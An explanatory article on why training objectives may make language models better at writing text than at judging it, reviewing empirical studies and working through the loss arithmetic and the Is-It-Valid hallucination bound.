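# Why training objectives could make language models generate better than they evaluate

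## What does it mean for a model to generate better than it evaluates?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text based on the words so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. ChatGPT and similar chatbots produce their replies this way. People use these models both to write things, such as summaries or software, and to judge what a person or another model has written. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use models as judges too. They use the judgments to rank models, to train new ones and, in some proposals, to monitor systems whose output no person has time to read.

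People who are skilled at a task can usually judge it to some degree. A person who can write a decent short story, for example, can also say what happens in it. Language models break this pattern often enough that researchers have looked for a reason. One group of explanations attributes the gap to training, which rewards a model for producing good text but seldom requires it to judge text.

A model that generates better than it evaluates can fail in ways that look quite trivial. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for a two-paragraph story about three people building a house. GPT-4 wrote a fluent story in which Bob, an architect, and his two friends decide to build "after years of saving money and sketching designs", and Bob then sketches a two-storey country house with a wooden porch. When asked how many times Bob sketched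 the house, GPT-4 answered once, overlooking the earlier years of sketching. When asked what the friends probably did on their last break before they finished, it said they sat on the raw framework, which by then would have been behind walls and under a roof.

West and colleagues wrote these questions by hand and looked for simple ones that GPT-4 got wrong, so the story illustrates the failure but doesn't measure how common it is. The first answer can even be defended, because all three friends spend years sketching in the story and Bob is shown alone at the drawing board only once. Showing a general pattern requires controlled tests.

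### The stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, the first and largest of which is pretraining. The developer collects a vast body of text, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words), and gives the model the beginning of a passage. The model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Repeating this process, called next-token prediction, across the collected text produces a base model, which continues text in the manner of its sources. If given a question, it may answer it, or it may continue with a second question, as an exam paper would.

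Supervised fine-tuning makes the pretrained model more like an assistant. People write or select examples of requests with good replies, and next-token training continues on those examples.

Next comes preference training, in which a person or another model reads two replies to the same request and marks the better one. In the common version, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices and score any reply, then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. This adjustment is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely.

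Rewards can come from automatic tests instead of preferences. In mathematics, a test can compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming, it can run the code. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning with these checkable rewards. This training has produced reasoning models, which write out their steps at length before they answer.

During most of this training, the model writes replies, and a person who compares them, a reward model or an automatic test judges them. Some fine-tuning examples ask the model for a judgement, such as whether a film review is favourable, but at every stage it mainly writes text that answers a request.

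### The human yardstick

Generation means producing a text that answers a request. Evaluation means deciding whether a given text is correct or good, or answering questions about it. The output of evaluation is a verdict, such as "correct" or "answer B is better".

Comparing the two skills directly runs into a problem of units. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets a quarter of the questions right, while a model that writes random words gets no summary right at all. A score of 70% on the one is no match for 70% on the other. West and colleagues dealt with this by putting people into the definition. Let g be a score for generation on a task t, and u a score for what they call understanding, which covers both choosing between answers and answering questions about a text. Their hypothesis is

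$$g(\text{human}, t) = g(\text{model}, t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}, t) - u(\text{model}, t) > \epsilon$$

A person who produces outputs as good as the model's will show a better understanding of such outputs than the model does, by more than some reasonably large margin ε.

The hypothesis compares models with people, so it does not require a model to score lower at judging than at writing. Suppose a model writes an acceptable summary 85% of the time and picks the right summary from a list 90% of the time. If people who write equally good summaries pick the right one 98% of the time, the model is still eight points short. This shortfall is an evaluation deficit, which means the model judges a kind of output worse than people who produce it equally well. The same model can also have a verification advantage, which means it checks answers more reliably than it produces them. *Judging Is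 Not Enumerating* (2026) and *The Future of Facts* (2026) report this advantage for some tasks.

In a side experiment, West and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write text under rigid constraints, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft" as the third word, "beach" as the seventh and "math" as the tenth. They then asked it whether the text met the constraints. GPT-4 was often better at checking than at writing. But they note that such checks are trivial for people, so any mistakes would still put GPT-4 below the human standard for checking.

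### Testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against people

For language, West and colleagues ran two kinds of test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 500 examples from each of 13 existing datasets. The datasets covered dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference.

The selective test gives a model the same task in two forms. The model first writes a response, which crowd workers judge as acceptable or not, and separately picks the correct response from a list. A dataset supports the hypothesis when a model does better than people at writing but worse at picking. At least one of the two models showed this pattern on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both showed it on 7. Workers also often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones for qualities other than correctness, citing their greater length, more elegant style and additional information.

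The human scores for writing and picking come from different people. For the writing score, workers rated the datasets' reference answers, which other people had written. For the picking score, the researchers compared the majority vote of three workers, all of whom had passed a qualifying round, with a single answer from the model. Three careful people voting will usually make fewer mistakes than one of them alone, so the comparison probably somewhat overstates the human lead at picking. This effect would have to be large to account for a pattern across 10 datasets, but small leads on individual datasets deserve little weight.

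The models' accuracy at picking the right answer also depended heavily on the wrong options. The clearest case is XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. When the wrong options were summaries of other articles, GPT-4 chose correctly every time. To make harder options, the researchers replaced up to two names or other details in the article with others of the same type from the same article, then had GPT-4 summarise the altered version. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19% against these, while people stayed consistently accurate. The drop was far steeper than on FaithDial, a dialogue dataset treated the same way.

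The drop from 100% to 19% shows that no single figure describes how well GPT-4 judges summaries. GPT-4 may have failed to notice the swapped details. A tendency to favour text in its own style would produce the same errors, because GPT-4 wrote the hard options and a person wrote the correct one. The experiment's design does not separate these two explanations.

In the interrogative test, the model wrote a text and then answered multiple-choice questions about it. For example, for XSUM it wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick that summary out of several. The test included only texts that people had approved. Both models often answered questions about their own texts incorrectly, and people who read those texts did consistently better.

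That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The hypothesis concerns how well people answer questions about *their own* writing, which West and colleagues didn't measure. They assumed that accuracy would be high, so they didn't collect human texts. The assumption is easy to accept for simple questions about a short story. But the test showed that human readers understood GPT-4's text better than GPT-4 did, and that result is as much about reading as about writing. The paper suggests the training objective as one possible cause of the gap.

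### One model in both roles

Two further studies from early 2024 compared a model's answers with the same model's verdicts, without involving people. They are therefore only indirect evidence about the deficit, but they help show what goes wrong.

Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, used 905 questions from TriviaQA, a public set of quiz questions with known answers. In December 2023 they put the questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and a small open model, Vicuna-13b, and three of the researchers marked the answers by hand. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 then graded the other models' answers without seeing the correct answers, each using a marking scheme it had written.

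| Judge | Own answers correct | Verdicts correct, average | Verdicts correct on Vicuna's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered better than they judged, and PaLM-2 did the reverse. Most of the drop comes from the last column, where the models graded Vicuna's answers. When GPT-4 graded GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2, it was right 88% and 87% of the time, about as often as when it answered the questions itself. Vicuna got only 46% of the questions right, so its answers gave the judges many more errors to catch. GPT-3.5's score of 0.33 is still odd, because a judge that marked every answer correct would have scored about 0.46. Oh and colleagues mention that Vicuna often added new questions to its answers and that the judges labelled such replies inconsistently, so part of the shortfall may be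 a disagreement about how to mark them.

Another of their results is harder to explain away. On questions that a judge had itself answered correctly, it judged other models' answers correctly only 80 to 90% of the time. The model could produce the right answer and still accept a wrong one or reject a right one, which a person who knows the answer to a quiz question would rarely do.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, avoided the problem of units by scoring generation and judgement on the same measure. They had a model produce several answers to the same question and scored one of them, picked at random, to get the generation score. They then showed the model all of its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored its choice. A model that chose blindly would on average match the generation score, so the difference between the two scores is what the model's judgement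 adds.

It added almost nothing. The experiments covered four tasks and 14 models: Phi-3-mini, six LLaMA-2 and four LLaMA-3 models (half base, half chat), Mixtral, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo.

The average difference was −0.76 percentage points on school mathematics problems, −0.99 on TriviaQA and +0.06 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On MT-Bench, which tests instruction-following on a ten-point scale, it was −0.06 points. Choosing produced a statistically significant gain in only two of the 56 comparisons the paper counts, both on TriviaQA. The gains were 3.2 points for the largest LLaMA-2 base model and 2.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

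Jiang and colleagues took "choosing is no better than generating" as their null hypothesis, and failing to reject it is only weak support for it, particularly where a test has little room to detect a gain. If a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, choosing among them can't change the score, and GPT-4-turbo already got 93.6% of the mathematics problems right with a randomly drawn answer. The strongest models did tend to choose slightly better than they generated. Easier wrong options also helped models choose, much as with XSUM. When the researchers replaced a model's wrong TriviaQA answers with the right answers to unrelated questions, choosing beat generating by a wide margin.

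Two of Jiang and colleagues' comparisons concern training. Chat models, which had gone through fine-tuning and preference training, gained no more from choosing than base models did. Two models from Google's Flan family, which were pretrained to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it, gained four to six points on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This fits the idea that next-token prediction is part of the cause. But the Flan models also learned from different data and were extensively fine-tuned on collections of tasks that include many classification problems, and the researchers advise caution.

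### Newer models

These models are all old now, and their scores don't indicate how current systems would perform. Studies of newer models have used different designs, so they extend the 2023 result but are not strict replications of it.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran the test most similar to the interrogative test in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They asked models to produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept such as slant rhyme, and then asked in a separate query whether the text was an example. On a scale where 0 means that the two always agreed and 1 means agreement no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini scored 0.04 and 0.03. Reasoning does not explain all of the difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.09 without it, lower than the 0.16 of o1-mini, a reasoning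 model. A limitation of the measure is that it counts a model as inconsistent when the model writes a bad rhyme and then correctly rejects it.

In the same study, seven models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When their definitions were correct, they misjudged roughly 27% of the examples they were given and failed to produce a suitable example 40% of the time. By raw error rates, they were better at judging than generating. After the researchers rescaled the judging errors to allow for guessing, the judging error rate became 0.55 and judging looked weaker. The result again depends on the units used. Comparing the models with people would settle which skill is weaker, but here too the comparison relies on an assumption that a person who can define a concept will not make such mistakes.

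In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models as writers and as judges, using GPT-4o's preferences as the standard. They first discarded about half of the comparisons because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. On a set of demanding requests, the two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.97, which means that better writers tend to be better judges. This doesn't show whether all 15 models judge worse than people who write equally well, because a rank correlation measures only whether the models fall in the same order on both tasks.

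The link between generating and evaluating is weaker on individual questions. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven judges, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Medium 3, and found that a model's ability to answer a question correlated only weakly with its ability to judge another model's answer to it. All eleven accepted more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. A judge with this bias does well on good answers and badly on poor ones, as Vicuna did.

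How well a model evaluates also depends on the format of the question. According to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), choosing an answer from a list is much easier for models than judging whether a single answer is correct, and on two popular benchmarks judging a single answer was almost as hard as producing one. The 2023 selective test used lists, the easier format.

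The most direct challenge to the older findings comes from *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models give historically plausible answers. It took low-scoring answers that models had written freely and reused them as wrong options in a multiple-choice test. All the reasoning models tested could reject their own wrong answers. *Chronologic* notes that this conflicts with West and colleagues, and suggests that imitating the past may be unusually easy to criticise, or that reasoning models may have changed the balance between generating and evaluating. A model that makes almost no errors as a judge can have no evaluation deficit on that task, however well people would score. But the test also gave these models a correct answer to choose, which an overseer checking a single piece of work usually doesn't have.

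## What does next-token prediction reward, and what does it leave untrained?

Pretraining adjusts a model to lower a single number, the loss, which measures how poorly the model predicted a text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the text, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The expression after the logarithm is the probability the model gave this token after reading the tokens before it. The logarithm and the minus sign turn that probability into a penalty, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the token, ln 2 (about 0.69) if it gave the token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The sum adds up the penalties over the whole text. Because the probabilities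 of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the text, a low loss means that the model gives the text as a whole a high probability.

Nothing in the formula measures whether the text is true or good. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, points out that the text itself supplies both the inputs and the targets, so nobody has to label anything. This lets developers train on trillions of tokens, but it also means the model is trained to predict false sentences in the same way as true ones. It learns to predict judgments about a text in that way too. If a solution on a web page is followed by "This is wrong", the model is rewarded for predicting those words, but if the next exercise follows instead, the model gets no direct reward for being able to tell whether the solution was right.

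### What a verdict is worth

Suppose a 500-token answer is followed by one more token, either "correct" or "wrong", with both equally common. A model that can't judge the answer gives each verdict a probability of one half, so its loss on that token is 0.69 nats. Learning to judge perfectly would reduce that loss to zero. Now suppose the model instead gets better at predicting the answer itself, by 0.01 nats per token, which is equivalent to raising a probability from 50% to 50.5%. Over 500 tokens, that reduces the total loss by 5 nats, about seven times as much as perfect judgement would.

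If only one answer in a hundred is followed by a verdict, perfect judgement reduces the expected loss by about 0.007 nats per answer, while the tiny improvement in writing reduces it by about 700 times as much. The benefit of perfect judgement is smaller still if most answers are right. When 90% are right, a model that has learned only this proportion has an average loss of 0.33 nats per verdict, so perfect judgement can reduce the loss by at most that much.

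These figures are invented, and how often real text contains verdicts is an empirical question. Training can also improve writing and judging at once, and a large model has room for skills that lower the loss only slightly. The example shows which skill training would favour when the two compete for the model's capacity or for training time. As a model improves, further gains in writing become harder, and learning to judge may then be one of the easier ways left to lower the loss.

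### Three proposed causes

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues offer three hypotheses about the cause of the mismatch, which they leave for later work. The first is that the training objective directly encourages a model to reproduce its training text, and encourages understanding only where understanding helps with this. The second is that a model learns a medium, the writing of a great many people, rather than the writing of one individual. Its text therefore tends to have the right overall style and structure, at the expense of details that questions about the text would test. Models are also trained on so much text that they can often reuse an existing solution where a person would have to reason; an average reader would need more than 32 years to read Wikipedia. The third hypothesis is that because people find writing harder than judging, machine writing is more valuable,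 and developers may have chosen designs and training methods that favour it.

The economic explanation is the least developed. It rests on an analogy with how popular model designs work best for languages like English, which has had the most attention from researchers. Economic pressure can only affect models through choices such as the objective or training data. It could explain why developers made those choices, but not how the resulting training makes models worse at evaluating than generating. Accurate judgement also has market value, now that models are used as judges.

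The idea that models blend all their sources into one average author is easier to test. Such a model couldn't distinguish reliable writers from unreliable ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, found signs that models do distinguish them. They gave the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations from before it began each answer. The classifier could predict whether the answer would be truthful somewhat better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%.

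Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. The share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions didn't raise it. They conclude that the model had already learned to imitate a truthful kind of author, and that fine-tuning led it to imitate that kind when answering. Some of the gain may instead come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

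So a model of many authors can carry information about which of them to trust. But guessing what kind of author is speaking is different from checking what the author wrote, and the classifier worked before there was any answer to check. A judge that relied on such cues would accept a careful writer's mistakes and distrust an unreliable writer's correct claims.

The claim about the objective follows from the formula. The implied contrast with people is less certain, and West and colleagues say that human learning is not completely understood. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that people are predictors at any level where language models are only predictors, because people predict what they will sense next. If so, prediction alone can't explain why models judge worse than people, and the difference would have to lie in what each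 predicts. People can see the results of their mistakes, as when a badly mounted shelf falls, while models are trained mostly on text that somebody considered finished.

### Embers of autoregression

Another way to examine the objective is to predict what habits it should produce, then look for them in tasks where they hurt performance. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it). They expected models to do better on tasks that are common in internet text, and better when the correct answer is probable text, even where probability has no bearing on correctness.

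The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder but appears about 60 times less often. Both models decoded rot-13 much better. GPT-4 perfectly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13. When the same sentence had a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

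That wrong answer is fluent English, as the second prediction would suggest. McCoy and colleagues derive this prediction from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\; P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how probable the answer is as text in general. Only one decoding fits a given cipher text, so in principle the first factor is zero for every other candidate and the second makes no difference. In practice, a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so several candidates remain possible and their general probability as text helps decide between them. The researchers claim only that a model's behaviour should look as though it carried out this calculation, not that it does.

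To test the prediction, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, made a second set by replacing some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and made a third by shuffling the words of the second. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% when the answer was probable to 53% when it was improbable. Task frequency also mattered outside ciphers. GPT-4 translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin but only 23% into a rare variant. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same tendencies.

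McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder than others for a language model, not that the hard ones are impossible. Better prompts often help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a method that generates written instructions for a task, helped more on rare shifts than on common ones, although GPT-4o did worse with it.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of their earlier study on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tasks, but it did better on the common versions when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, it was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when they all began with the same letter. Even where accuracy was the same, it sometimes used far more tokens on the rare version. The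 answer's probability still had a clear effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The model is now two years old, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is today, but they show that reinforcement learning on reasoning had not removed it.

All of these tasks ask a model to produce something, so they aren't direct evidence about judging. A habit that harms production and judgement equally would not make models worse at judging than at producing. The argument extends to judging only with further assumptions. If training text contains fewer examples of checking answers than of giving them, accuracy at checking should suffer. And if the probability of a text influences a model's verdicts as it influences its answers, the model should be too lenient towards fluent errors and too strict with correct but unusual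 text.

McCoy and colleagues suggest one way this could happen inside a reasoning model. If o1 compares several lines of reasoning, it may favour those that end in a more probable answer because such answers seem more plausible. Musawi and Lu (2025) observed something similar in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* when they gave QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, cipher texts that decode to random letters. The model often questioned its own decoding because the result was not English, and ran out of tokens before settling on an answer. DeepSeek-R1 correctly decoded the one such text they tried, but only after repeatedly doubting the result for the same reason. Such doubt is usually sensible, since most coded messages contain real words, but it misled QwQ-32B here because the task was designed to break that rule.

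### Does predicting text train judgement indirectly?

The worked example included only written verdicts, but a text's correctness can affect what follows even when nobody states it. If a student's solution contains an error, the teacher's reply, the mark and the corrected version all depend on that error. A model that detects the error can predict them better, so training rewards detecting it.

Boris the Brave (2026) argues in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* that the computation a model performs on each token feeds into its predictions of all the later tokens in the passage, often tens of thousands of them. Training can therefore favour computation that is useless for the next token but helps with many tokens after it. On this view, 0.69 nats understates the value of judging an answer, because one early judgement can lower the loss on many later tokens.

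The examples in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term* support the objection less well. A model needs the sum to continue "Nine plus nine makes", but supplying "eighteen" is generation. To reward evaluation, a text would have to contain "seventeen" and then continue in a way that depends on the mistake. The other example is a detective novel that ends with the murderer's name. Predicting the name requires weighing evidence and rejecting false accounts, but with six equally likely suspects, getting it right reduces the total loss over the entire book by only ln 6, or 1.8 nats.

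Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, calculated the value of indirect judgement in a simplified case. Each training text makes two statements, for example about the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both are true, and otherwise both contain random answers. A model that can tell whether the first statement is true knows what to expect of the second. If there are very many possible answers, this knowledge lowers the average loss on the second answer by

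$$H(\rho) = -\rho \ln \rho - (1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho)$$

The saving is largest, at ln 2 nats, when half of the texts are true. This equals the saving from the explicit verdict, although no text in this corpus contains one. When 99% of the texts are true, as in the main experiments, the saving is only 0.056 nats. Small networks trained on such texts still learned to separate true statements from false ones. They memorised the individual facts quickly and learned the separation more slowly, after which their loss fell further.

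This is good evidence that prediction can produce some ability to judge without any verdicts to copy, but the ability is limited. "True" in this experiment means the answer that usually goes with a subject in the training data, and the network detects a falsehood by comparing the stated answer with the one it would have given. This comparison can catch errors about familiar facts, but it offers no obvious way to find the flaw in a new argument, for which the network has no stored answer.

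The saving also depends on errors occurring together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in news articles with a factuality label for every event mentioned. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. These figures imply that knowing whether one mention is false lowers the expected loss of guessing whether another is false by only about 0.0002 nats. The labels are also a loose stand-in for errors, because they record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly denies a rumour would count as containing a falsehood.

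The indirect pressure to judge correctness is likely to be much stronger where later text depends closely on whether earlier text was right. For example, a program may be followed by a long error message that depends on the exact fault, or a forum post by replies that correct it. Even in such text, a model can sometimes rely on an easier cue instead of judging correctness. If careless spelling predicts a hostile reply nearly as well as a mistake does, the model can get most of the reduction in loss without checking whether the post is right.

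The two kinds of skill are hard to separate in technical writing. Ranard (2026) built a benchmark in which a model reads a paper up to the middle of a displayed equation and writes a forecast of the rest. A second model then scores whether the forecast makes the actual ending more probable. Ranard describes the task as a mixture of surface-level text modelling and inference that depends on reasoning, so predicting equations well doesn't by itself show that a model has checked them.

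Proofs with undetected errors are a harder case for the objection. An author who makes a mistake in the third line without noticing will write the fourth as though the third were right. To predict the fourth line well, a model has to continue as though the third were right too. An ideal predictor might still gain something from spotting the mistake, perhaps because a false step makes the later lines slightly odd. But training directly rewards continuing the argument as its author would, and an author who had seen the error would have removed it before publishing.

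## Would a perfect model of text already contain an evaluator?

During pretraining, a model only scores existing text. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that every language model that can write documents can also score them. It therefore seems odd that pretraining should produce a model that writes better than it judges.

A perfect model of text would have no such problem with verdicts. Suppose the training text contains many answers followed by a verdict, and the model's probabilities match the true frequency of every combination of answer and verdict. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the verdict on a particular answer $x$ is "wrong":

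$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(x \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong}) + P(x \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}$$

If one answer in ten is marked "wrong", and $x$ is 30 times as common among those answers as among the ones marked "correct", the probability that $x$ is marked "wrong" is 3/3.9, or about 77%. A model that has every quantity on the right-hand side correct also has this probability correct, without separate training in judgement.

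A perfect model of text would evaluate an answer by predicting what people would write after it. If most people who comment on a popular misconception endorse it, the model will give "correct" a high probability, so its evaluations are only as accurate as theirs. A perfect model is also out of reach, since learning it would take far too much text. A more useful question is how accurately a model that writes well but imperfectly can evaluate answers.

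### The Is-It-Valid reduction

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) answers part of this question. Its explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, rests on an inequality between a model's errors in generating text and its errors in judging it.

A finite set of plausible texts is divided into valid texts $V$ and errors $E$. The training text comes from a distribution $p$ that contains only valid texts. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate when generating text, err, is the total probability that $\hat p$ gives to $E$.

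The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test cases are valid texts drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors, with every error in $E$ equally likely. Nobody has to ask the model for a verdict. A simple rule accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. (A model that wrote nothing but errors, all equally often, would give each one exactly this probability.) Let err$_{iiv}$ be the share of cases the rule gets wrong, which would be 50% for a judge that guessed. Then

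$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{iiv} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

To define $\delta$, let $A$ be the texts that the rule accepts and $B$ the texts that it rejects. Then $\delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$, the difference between how often the model writes texts in $A$ and how often they occur in the training distribution. Using $B$ instead of $A$ gives the same value, because their probabilities add up to one.

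The proof is short. Write $D$ for probability in the test. When the rule wrongly accepts a text, the text is an error, and each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. But the model writes every accepted text with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Therefore

$$\hat p(A \cap E) \ge 2\,D(A \cap E)$$

When the rule wrongly rejects a text, the text is valid. Such texts make up $p(B)/2$ of the test, because the training distribution contains no errors. The model writes rejected texts with a total probability of at least $p(B) - \delta$. At most $|V|$ of them are valid, each with a probability of no more than $1/|E|$, so valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that total. The rest must be errors:

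$$\hat p(B \cap E) \ge p(B) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|} = 2\,D(B \cap V) - \delta - \frac{|V|}{|E|}$$

Adding the two lines gives the inequality.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model with no information about it can only give each date a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong. Because 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364, the rule rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half of the test. With $\delta$ at zero, the inequality implies that the model writes a wrong date at least 99.73% of the time. Its actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

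Kalai and colleagues use the inequality in this direction, to show that a model will write errors wherever it can't tell errors from valid text. From a related argument they conclude that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But the inequality can also be rearranged to limit how bad the judge can be:

$$\text{err}_{iiv} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right)$$

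If 10% of a model's output is wrong, there are 200 possible errors for every valid text, and $\delta$ is zero, then the rule misclassifies at most (0.10 + 0.005)/2, or 5.25%, of the test. Under these conditions, a model that generates text well must also contain a fairly good evaluator. Kalai and colleagues describe generating valid text as "in some sense harder" than judging validity, because generation requires implicitly deciding whether each candidate is valid.

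Which task is "harder" again depends on how error is measured. A judge that guesses is wrong 50% of the time, while a writer that picks texts at random from this set is wrong 99.5% of the time. A judge with an error rate of 5.25% and a writer with an error rate of 10% therefore each make about a tenth as many errors as they would by guessing. On that scale, the inequality guarantees that the judge is about as good as the writer, or better.

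The guarantee also needs a small $\delta$. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, provided that sentence counts as valid. The rule would accept that sentence and nothing else. If the sentence makes up 2% of the training distribution, the rule rejects the other 98% of valid text and gets 49% of the test wrong. This model is a flawless writer and a worthless judge, and its $\delta$ is 0.98. (Whether a learner that sees only valid examples can write varied text and still be unable to recognise it is a separate problem.)

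Pretraining works against such a model because the model would predict text very badly. More generally, a model's probabilities can be adjusted by multiplying those of all accepted texts by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from one. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small increase or decrease in the factor would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end pretraining with $\delta$ close to zero.

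Later stages of training don't preserve this property. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a model that has learned not to hallucinate *should* have a large mismatch. If $\delta$ were 0.3 in the example above, the limit on the judge's error would rise from 5.25% to 20.25%. The guarantee is therefore strongest for base models, but the models people use as judges have usually been through the later stages.

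### Random errors and plausible ones

Is-It-Valid draws its errors at random, and most random errors are easy. Suppose there are a million errors and 5,000 valid texts. A model spends 10% of its probability on 1,000 of the errors, one in ten thousand each, and never writes the rest. The threshold is one in a million, so the rule accepts all 1,000 and is wrong about every error the model writes. But if it also accepts every valid text, it gets only 0.05% of the test wrong, because a random error is almost always one the model never writes.

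The inequality therefore gives little assurance that a model can check its own work, or the work of a similar model, because the errors to catch are exactly the ones to which such models assign high probability. On West and colleagues' summary test, GPT-4 performed perfectly against unrelated summaries and poorly against its own, which is compatible with the inequality.

The assumption that training text contains no errors also makes the judge look more accurate than it would be in practice. Kalai and colleagues reasonably make this assumption to show that models would hallucinate even then. But people repeat misconceptions in real text, and a model that predicts this text well will give some of them more than the threshold probability, so the judge will accept them as valid.

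### How much a low loss permits

Developers usually track pretraining by the loss, and a low loss says surprisingly little about what a model will write. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain why with an example about images that applies equally to text. Combine an excellent model $p$ with a source of pure noise $q$:

$$m(x) = 0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)$$

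Samples from this mixture are noise 99% of the time. But the mixture gives any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model gives it, so its loss is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, for the entire image. Even on small 32-by-32-pixel images, the losses of different models can differ by thousands of nats. Spread over a 500-token answer, 4.6 nats would be less than 0.01 nats per token.

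The same mixture can still judge well. When it reads a text $x$ and predicts a verdict, it effectively asks which of its two components the text came from. The weight on the excellent component is

$$\alpha = \sigma\big(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the excellent component gives the text a log-probability 15 nats higher than the noise does, which is a small difference for a long text, $\alpha$ is 99.997%. The mixture then evaluates the text almost exactly as its excellent component would. It therefore evaluates well even though it generates terrible text, which is the reverse of an evaluation deficit.

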